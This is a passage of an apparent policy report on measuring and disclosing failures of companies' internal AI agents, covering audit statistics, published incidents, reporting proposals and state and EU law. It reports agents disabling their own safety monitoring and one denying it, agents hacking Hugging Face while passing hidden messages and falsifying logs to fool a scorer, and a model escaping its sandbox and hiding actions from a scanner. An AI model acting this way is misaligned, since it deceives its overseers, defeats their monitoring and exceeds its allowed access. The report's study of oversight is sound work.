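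*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports 11 naturally occurring failures, 7 of which were runs that stopped silently before the work was done. A simple check for completion found all seven. Excluding unfinished runs as technical faults would have removed most of the failures from the data.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to exclude runs. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves a run out of the denominator if the judge could not reach a verdict and nobody found a violation. It separately tracks how many runs received a verdict in each test condition, so a reader who disagrees with the exclusions can put the runs back and calculate the worst case.

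### Failures that reviewers miss

Reviewers can overlook failures even in complete transcripts. If two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. It was first used in software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

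Say a company's security team finds 40 failures in a set of transcripts and an outside auditor finds 30, with 20 in common. The auditor has found half of the team's 40. If the auditor also catches half of all failures, the 30 it found imply a total of 60. The team and the auditor have seen 50 different failures between them, so an estimated 10 were seen by neither. The formula is:

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

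*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of this formula that corrects for small samples. With the numbers above, it gives an estimated total of 59.5, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70. A company therefore needs to publish the overlap along with the two totals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for cases where nobody recorded the overlap, but treats capture-recapture as the better choice when it is available.

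The estimate depends on four assumptions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out for medical records. For transcripts, these are that both reviewers examine the same set of runs, that it is possible to tell when both have found the same failure, that neither relies on the other's work, and that every failure is equally easy for a given reviewer to find.

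Agent transcripts are likely to break the last assumption. Suppose there are actually 100 failures, but neither reviewer can see 40 of them, perhaps because they happened in erased parts of the runs. Of the other 60, the security team catches two thirds and the auditor catches half. They again find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is again 60, and the reviewers cannot tell from their counts that 40 more failures exist.

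Two reviews that use the same AI model may share blind spots. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read their transcripts, and a search for falsified tool calls missed several cases that the investigators already knew about. A second search with the same model might well have missed them too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, reports that the assumptions behind capture-recapture do not fully hold in software inspection and that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. The paper proposes a correction based on past experience, which a company could copy only if it had earlier reviews in which it eventually learned the true number of cases.

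Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one reviewer reads only network logs and another reads only the chain of thought, each may find what the other misses, and the small overlap will suggest many more failures than there are. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* gives an example with three sources of breast cancer cases. One pair of sources gave an estimate of 958 cases, while the other pairs gave 814 and 766. The researchers found that the two sources behind the highest estimate were not independent, merged them, and estimated about 803 cases.

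They could detect the problem only because they had a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three for this reason. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* describes an alternative, Chao's lower-bound estimator, as less sensitive to dependence between sources. It gives about 61 for the team and the auditor, so it would not reveal the 40 hidden failures either. No formula can count failures that leave no trace in any source.

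### Selected examples and replays

A single well-documented failure proves that an agent can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but it does not show how often the agent does so. If a company publishes three incidents, they might be all that happened, or the three mildest of 300.

Collecting more incident reports does not correct for uneven reporting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, cautions that its counts do not estimate how common incidents are or how risky a particular vendor is. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often, and safeguards that worked are rarely reported. A company could therefore look worse than its competitors because it disclosed more of its failures.

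Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If the side effect never appeared in trials, companies use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on its frequency from the number of people in those trials. This limit can be higher than the true frequency, especially when the trials are small, but it is based on a known number of people, whereas nobody knows how many side effects went unreported.

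Outsiders could estimate how often failures occur much better from a random sample of transcripts than from a company's own selection. Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* uses the rule of three to work out how many items an auditor must draw. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain failures, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and can recognise a failure when reading a transcript.

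Selection also affects replays, such as the one OpenAI used before it restored access to its long-running model. A developer that replays only the runs in which the model misbehaved should expect some to go better even if nothing has changed, because chance contributed to the original failures.

A failed run may not fail again when replayed, even without new safeguards, so the developer needs a comparison group of replays without them. Suppose it replays 100 failed runs with the new safeguards, and an unwanted action succeeds in 15. If 60 of the 100 fail again without the safeguards, the reduction is 75%, not the 85% that the first set of replays alone would suggest. If only 15 fail again without them, the safeguards have made no measurable difference.

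Evaluating a monitor requires the same kind of comparison. If a developer picks failures that its old monitor missed, the old monitor's score on those runs is zero by construction, and almost any other monitor will seem better. The old monitor might catch some of these failures if the environments were run again, since the model will act a little differently each time. The developer should therefore run each environment several times with the old safeguards and several times with the new ones, and publish both sets of results. OpenAI did not describe such a comparison for its own replay.

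### The minimum figures for a partial report

Medical researchers already have reporting standards for such studies. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* asks them to explain how they determined their sample size. In one of its model examples, a Swedish hospital study, the researchers drew extra records because they expected 10% to be unavailable or incomplete.

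For a partial report on internal agents, readers would need at least:

- the number of runs started, with total hours and actions, for each model version and set of safeguards
- the number of complete, partial, altered and missing transcripts, with the reasons for the gaps
- the definition of a failure, including the severity scale and whether blocked attempts count
- the number of runs with at least one failure, and the total number of failures
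- how many transcripts somebody reviewed, whether the reviewers saw the chain of thought, and what share of known failures they caught
- the overlap between reviews, if there was more than one
- how the company chose any examples it published
- the same figures for a comparison group, if the company claims an improvement.

A company could publish the figures needed to estimate an upper bound on its agent's failure rate without releasing any transcripts. For instance, it might report 3,000 independent runs, 2,990 complete transcripts and no failures found, along with a test in which its reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted failures. If the 90% catch rate is taken at face value, the upper bound on the failure rate for the reviewed runs is about 0.11%. If all ten runs with missing transcripts had failed, the bound for the whole set would be about 0.44%, and those ten runs would account for three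 quarters of it.

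## What companies publish and why they withhold transcripts

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published a lot about their internal agents, but seldom the figures needed to estimate a failure rate. Most of it appeared in system cards, risk reports, incident posts and technical reports, which vary in how much detail they give about what the agents did.

### System cards and risk reports

System cards consist largely of test results. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean 5 flags against 10, which might easily be chance, or 500 against 1,000, which could not. Astra's rate would be about one flag in 10,800 tasks in the first case and one in 108 in the second.

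OpenAI concluded that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an online commentary, objects that flags from everyday tasks cannot support a claim about alignment in general, and that a company should say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. The objection is fair, although OpenAI's system card does discuss how far the results generalise and how a model's awareness of being tested limits them.

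A company can publish a risk report separately from a model release. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reported a few dozen significant incidents but did not give the number of sessions.

Risk reports can also contain admissions that would be out of place in a product announcement. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". They also note Anthropic's disclosure that it had accidentally trained against Mythos Preview's chain of thought and was unsure how much this had affected the final model's reasoning. This kind of training can teach a model to write reasoning that satisfies a grader, so anyone who reads the model's transcripts needs to know about it.

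### Incident posts and technical reports

In an incident post, a company describes one or more failures soon after they happen. OpenAI's July post about its long-running model described two failures and three actions that the new safeguards had missed, but did not give the number of runs. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi calls the post candid and reports that OpenAI did not share it from the company's official account because it worried the post would look like self-promotional hype. An account of a model escaping its restrictions also shows what the model can do. thezvi thought the decision was right, but it probably meant that fewer people saw the post.

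OpenAI gave more useful numbers for its monitoring of internal coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, called the disclosure a rare look at how a leading developer tracks such agents. In its first five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (Entrelíneas, 2026), a Spanish-language news report. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the most severe level.

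If "tens of millions" means anything from 10 to 90 million, between one in 10,000 and one in 90,000 trajectories triggered a moderate alert. This alert rate includes false alarms and omits whatever the monitor missed.

Technical reports reconstruct a single event in much more detail. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August 2026. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI included several examples of what the models were thinking and doing. OpenAI chose those examples and left out some identifying details. According to Axios, the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing provider, and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name.

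A developer can only report failures it has noticed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It published the technical report 37 days later.

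The table compares what each document offers someone trying to estimate how often agents fail.

| Document | Failure count | Number of runs | What readers see of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, GPT-6 Astra | Flags relative to Sol | More than 54,000 simulated tasks | Summary of results |
| Risk update, Claude Mythos Preview | "A few dozen" significant incidents | Not given with the count | Prose accounts of selected incidents |
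| OpenAI's monitoring figures | About 1,000 moderate alerts | "Tens of millions" | Aggregate figures |
| OpenAI's July incident post | Two failures, three missed actions | Not given | Prose |
| OpenAI's October incident report | Two failures, "several" related cases | Not given | Prose with a few quoted phrases |
| OpenAI's August technical report | One attack, told in detail | 898 test tasks, according to a companion post | Selected examples of reasoning and actions |

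For all three sets of failures that OpenAI reported in July, August and October, the public has prose and excerpts instead of whole transcripts.

### The October 2026 report

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had disabled or weakened its monitoring during routine engineering work, and that one of them had then denied it. The incidents occurred on 3 and 6 October, 17 and 14 days before the report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the report appeared on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, which the company describes as "informal updates" from its team.

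OpenAI published before it knew the cause, and acknowledged that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the company was still trying to determine whether the agents had followed their instructions overzealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem, but an agent inclined to evade monitoring might find another reason to do so.

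Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) lists the tests OpenAI planned. OpenAI would build paired evaluations, which could compare how an agent treats a safety monitor with how it treats another component that gets in its way. It would also examine the models' internal activity and restart agents many times from the same point in a run. If an agent made the same choice in 60 of 100 restarts, the original incident would look typical of the model, whereas 1 in 100 would suggest a rare lapse. OpenAI could publish that rate without the transcript.

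According to the report, neither incident received the highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. An outsider might have expected an agent that interferes with its own monitoring to rank higher. OpenAI had also seen "several cases" in which an agent launched other work without monitoring, but did not say how many. It has since updated Auto-Review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

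Publishing early let other developers look for the same problem in their own systems within weeks. It also gave readers OpenAI's first interpretation without the evidence needed to check it. The company wrote that the agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken safeguards, which leans towards the more innocent explanation. Outsiders would need the exact wording of the agents' reasoning to judge whether they misread their instructions or were looking for a pretext, and they have only a few phrases of it.

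### Trade secrets and competitors

A research agent's transcript can contain unreleased code, experimental results and a company's plans. Even summary figures can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from a model's family or its share of the company's computing power. Rivals who saw a company shift computing power towards internal use might also automate their own research faster.

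Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. Delay suits trade secrets because they lose value as newer models replace the ones they relate to. They recommend reporting computing power in normalised figures, which show a proportion or a trend without the underlying totals. They note that Anthropic already tracks the growth in its computing power with such a measure.

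Normalised figures work less well for failures, because "zero failures per 1,000 runs" does not show how many runs the company reviewed. Publishing a minimum, such as "at least 3,000 independent runs", is enough to give readers an upper bound on the failure rate without revealing the exact total to competitors.

Publishing raw reasoning could also help competitors train their own models. Training one model on another's output is known as distillation, and chains of thought are particularly useful for this because they show how the model reached its answers. Delaney and colleagues cite a February 2026 post by Anthropic on detecting and preventing distillation attacks.

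The risk that others will train models on published transcripts is a strong reason not to release thousands of them. It is a weak reason to withhold two or three that document a serious incident, because they would provide very little training data. Summarising the reasoning would protect the company but could remove the evidence needed to tell a mistake from deliberate evasion. Confidential access is a better solution. For example, ITPro reports that Apollo Research will receive training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions under OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors.

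### Private data and unrepaired weaknesses

Agents that work for employees also read what employees write. In one of the October cases, a researcher had asked the agent to work from staff feedback on Slack, so a full transcript would probably include colleagues' comments. Those comments would be just as private if the company published the transcript later. The company can remove names and personal details, but someone has to check every tool result, and a run can have thousands. A company can more easily justify withholding the names of affected people and organisations than withholding how many there were.

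Companies have the best case for delaying publication when a weakness is still unfixed, because publishing a working way around a safeguard could help attackers. Delaney and colleagues also advise companies deciding what to redact to consider that a misbehaving model might get hold of the information.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. They think companies can generally describe alignment practices in public without exposing specific vulnerabilities, but should be more careful about safeguards. Companies still seem able to describe safeguards in general terms. In its November policy statement, OpenAI said that it contains models with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI went further in the October report, where it admitted to a gap in how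 it enforced monitoring that it was still closing.

A security delay should therefore end when the company has fixed the weakness. If it sets no date for the repair, outsiders cannot tell a temporary delay from a permanent refusal.

### Legal exposure

Disclosures can become evidence against the company that makes them. On 4 August 2026, several states raised the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in a news release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI published its detailed technical report two days later, despite the prospect of legal action.

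California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to report voluntarily. A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that OpenAI should have published less.

But the lawsuit also shows the legal risk of publishing too little. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of an agent but told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are correct and cover the same kind of incident, the public knew of about a third of them. California also accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its products. The court has not tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily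 result in a successful attack.

Summaries and redacted documents may not satisfy an investigator. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI handed over material including "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, and dealt constructively with the attorney general.

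None of the proposed remedies fully solves the problem of legal exposure. Confidential disclosure offers limited protection, as shown when the figure of more than 80 became public through the state's lawsuit. A prosecutor may have a duty to use information that an independent reviewer could agree to keep confidential. Delaying publication helps little, since investigators can demand the records in the meantime. The best reply to the worry about legal exposure is that a company faces more trouble if a court later finds its public account incomplete.

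Reputation is a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries and private reports can limit public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. They also cite METR's warning that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves too closely. This may be the most serious objection to compulsory publication, because if nobody investigates a failure, the company has nothing to disclose, even in private. Confidential reviews reduce the incentive to avoid investigating, but the public must then rely on the reviewer's judgement.

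### The burden of reporting

No company could redact tens of millions of transcripts by hand, but it could redact those from two serious incidents. Publishing the number of alerts and runs should take little extra work if the company's monitor already records them. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and safety cases. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse the cost in staff time and money.

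Delaney and colleagues try to limit the work of reporting by having companies focus on their riskiest internal system and reuse recent evaluations that are still valid. If little had changed, a routine report could largely confirm the previous one.

### Charnock and colleagues' four categories

The two main proposals of 2026 set out what companies should report about internal models. Charnock and colleagues organise theirs as questions in four categories.

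The questions about *capabilities* cover how the internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ, for example in carrying out cyberattacks. Companies would report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. They would also report how much of the computing used internally to run models goes to internally deployed ones, as a share averaged over the month before publication.

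Under *usage*, a company would list the kinds of tasks it gives the models and how long the models typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). It would also report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The *safety mitigations* category covers monitoring, human approval, logging and other safeguards, and how the company has tried to defeat them. It also includes results from tests of misalignment and monitorability.

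For *governance*, companies would explain which uses they prohibit, how often they review their rules, who has access, and how staff can report problems. They would also say which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond.

Because companies may not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four that they think offer large benefits with little burden. These cover which behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how the capabilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to its training systems experts review.

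One proposal is for companies to publish a separate report on internal deployment every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, rather than a section in a system card. System cards follow the release schedule and might omit internal work that did not contribute to the released model. Companies would share the sensitive details privately with regulators and trusted reviewers.

The proposal is weaker on incidents. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosing recent ones, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company, would help outsiders judge how often such risks materialise and how serious they are. Yet their questions cover incident reporting channels and post-incident reviews, not the incidents themselves. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active, how long each had lasted, and how long the tasks were, but gave these measures of exposure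 lower priority.

### Delaney and colleagues' risk-report standard

Delaney and colleagues propose that companies write a safety case for internal use. The company would make separate arguments about misbehaviour by AI systems and about employees who misuse or steal a model. Each argument would address three factors:

- *means*, or whether the model or insider has the ability to cause harm, including covertly
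- *motive*, or whether they are inclined to do so
- *opportunity*, or whether access controls and monitoring would leave them a chance to do it undetected.

They expect that arguments based on a model's lack of means will weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity need regular testing, because controls can fail in unexpected ways. They think evidence about motive will matter most in the long run, but motive is hard to measure because a model may pretend to be aligned.

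As evidence of motive, companies would report any worrying autonomous behaviour during internal use, even if it did little harm, with a "deliberately low" threshold for inclusion. They would also address serious misalignment in other developers' models and explain why they do not expect it in their own. As evidence about opportunity, they would report security breaches and the fixes that followed, the share of known bad behaviour that AI monitors catch, and how often those monitors raise false alarms.

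The full report would go to a regulator, and the public would get a redacted summary. Companies would put details of their defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, since a malicious employee could exploit those details. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest arguments against its conclusions. If a category of evidence is missing, they want the report to explain why, because they argue that readers otherwise could not tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

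A technical annex would contain the prompts, scoring rules and other methods behind each evaluation, which would help others repeat the company's tests. It would not include transcripts of the agents' everyday work.

### Where the proposals differ

| | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | The public, with sensitive details for regulators and reviewers | Regulators, with a redacted public summary |
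| Models covered | Any model doing privileged tasks, released or not | Systems riskier than any the developer has released |
| Form | Answers to set questions | A safety case |
| Timing | Every 90 days, or after a significant change | Within 14 days if the safety case no longer holds; otherwise quarterly |
| Incidents | Recommended in the discussion but absent from the questions | Included as evidence, with a low threshold |
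| Transcripts | Not requested | Not requested |

The October failures show how the difference in coverage could matter. Both models were already available to the public, according to Engadget. Charnock and colleagues would clearly cover them because the agents were working on evaluations and internal software. Delaney and colleagues would cover them only if their access or safeguards inside OpenAI made them riskier than any system the company had released. Staff access to internal systems could well make them riskier, but OpenAI would make that judgement itself.

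If the October failures had undermined OpenAI's safety case, Delaney and colleagues would have required an update within 14 days, which is close to the time OpenAI actually took. Charnock and colleagues' schedule would have allowed up to 90 days if the company did not consider the failures a significant change. However, an update under the Delaney standard would have had to explain why continued use was acceptably safe, which would have been hard in October, when OpenAI could not yet explain its agents' behaviour.

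The proposals also set different tests for what is safe enough. Delaney and colleagues ask whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. Charnock and colleagues worry about a related comparison, in which a company defends its internal controls by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Comparing an unreleased model with public systems helps measure the extra danger it poses, but could also loosen a company's standard as public systems become more dangerous.

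Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report written under their proposal. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a published claim creates a record that regulators can later use against the company. The California lawsuit partly supports this argument, but it also suggests that a contradiction may emerge only after an investigation with subpoenas.

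### The lack of a norm for incomplete transcripts

There is no agreed norm for publishing incomplete transcripts, and laws that require reports or permit redactions do not set one. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure even for reporting publicly on internal models. A company that publishes an excerpt decides where the excerpt begins and ends, and whether to mention what it has cut.

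The closest existing model is Delaney and colleagues' requirement to explain omissions. They apply it to whole categories of evidence, but companies could extend it to individual transcripts by marking every cut and giving the reason. A reader would then know whether a missing passage contained a trade secret, was lost in a crash, or came from a log the agent had altered. The reason matters because a trade secret may have no bearing on the agent's conduct, while an altered log may be the most important evidence in the case.

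Readers would still have to trust the company's reasons for redactions unless someone independent had seen the unredacted transcript. A redaction summary statement partly solves this problem. Wijk and colleagues used one in their report on the Hugging Face attack to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. For most internal runs, nobody outside the company has read enough of the transcript to make such a statement.

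## What the law requires companies to report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and to report certain incidents to the authorities, mostly in confidence. No law in these jurisdictions requires a developer to hand over complete transcripts of its internal agents' work or to report how often those agents fail. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show they meet them.

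### Which companies and models the laws cover

SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers the extra training that produces a long-horizon agent. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must assess and report on internal use.

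SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not trigger a report. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not trigger one either. Under this definition, Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave the model to partners for security work, six weeks after widespread staff use began.

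New York uses almost the same definitions. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version moved closer to California's law but still differs markedly in some ways, including a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

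The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 of the AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly say whether internal use is in scope. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), say that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with the main pre-training run. That supports a duty to manage risks before release, but it is less clear what applies to a model the company never intends to sell. The Code of Practice defines "use" to include the developer's own use, but it binds only companies that sign it.

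### The duty to assess internal use

Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively" or sets a minimum standard for the review. A 24-hour review like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview could therefore be lawful, as long as the company had not committed to a longer review in its framework.

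The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent that deletes a colleague's work poses a catastrophic risk only if its conduct could plausibly lead to harm on that scale.

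According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. New York requires developers to explain this "in detail". In both states, a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

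### California's summaries of internal risk

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal for submitting these summaries. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. In New York, the authority must agree to any such change.

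Under SB 53, the developer summarises whatever assessments it has made. The law does not say how many there must be, how to carry them out or what the summary must contain, so a summary of a few paragraphs could be based on a long safety case or a short meeting. Charnock and colleagues similarly criticise both SB 53 and the EU Code for not specifying what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

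The public cannot see the summaries. They are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover the internal-use summaries. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York expressly lets its authority share such summaries with other government bodies.

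The EU Code is more specific about how a company uses its models. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how a model has been used and is expected to be used, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. They must also describe their security measures, which must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company. But this information goes in a model report, and under METR's example framework the developer completes that report before putting the model on the market. The AI Office might therefore learn about months of internal use only shortly before release, or not at all if the model is never released.

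The table compares the main rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the authority accepts | Description of use in the model report, for Code signatories |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
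| Public documents | Framework; transparency report at deployment | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
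| Record-keeping | Redacted information, for five years | The same | Code documentation, for at least ten years after the model reaches the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Critical safety incidents

Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and define them in the same way:

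- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an internal agent has caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss, only the deception category can apply. That category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

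Some press accounts describe these rules inaccurately. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overlooks the deception category when it reports that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability.

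A report to the California office needs little detail. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

In OpenAI's October incidents, two agents disabled or weakened the company's monitoring, and one then denied it. The incidents come closer to the deception category than most published cases because the agents were doing routine engineering work, not an evaluation, and the denial looks deceptive. It is less clear whether the incidents demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, but an agent that can switch off its own monitoring could do much more harm next time. The law does not say how large an increase is "material", and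 the developer is the first to judge. Incident reports are confidential, so the public would not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

### An agent that posts to a public site

Suppose an internal agent escapes its sandbox and posts a harmless research result on a public website, although its user told it not to. OpenAI's long-running model did something close to this with its pull request.

The developer probably would not have to report this under SB 53. Nobody has died or been injured, and the post has not caused a catastrophe. The agent got past a control, but not necessarily by deceiving anyone. The argument for reporting is stronger if the agent hid what it was doing. For example, OpenAI's model arguably used a deceptive technique against its developer when it disguised its actions from a security scanner, although it also explained the plan openly to its user. Even then, the developer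 would have to report the behaviour only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

An agent posting its own model's weights would not by itself require a report. The category for weights applies only if the leak results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the developer would again have to consider whether the agent had used deception.

The answers are the same under the RAISE Act, because it uses the same definition. If the incident qualified, the developer would have 72 hours to report it instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore could not delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished.

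In the EU, a harmless post is unlikely to count as a serious incident, but a leak of weights could. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets a five-day deadline for initial reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. It is uncertain whether that rule applies to a model that has never been on the market.

An incident below these thresholds could still appear in a confidential summary to California or New York if the developer considered it in a risk assessment. A thorough assessment of an agent that had just bypassed its sandbox should mention the bypass, but neither law explicitly requires this.

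### An agent that breaks into another company

Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that the state's law, SB 53, is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

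That conclusion is easy to defend under the categories that depend on harm. Nobody was killed or injured, and there is no public evidence of property damage close to $1 billion. It is harder to defend under the deception category. The agents exchanged hidden messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which arguably deceived OpenAI. But much of this was meant to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring". An official would also have to decide whether hundreds of agents working together to break into another company demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and could reasonably decide that it did.

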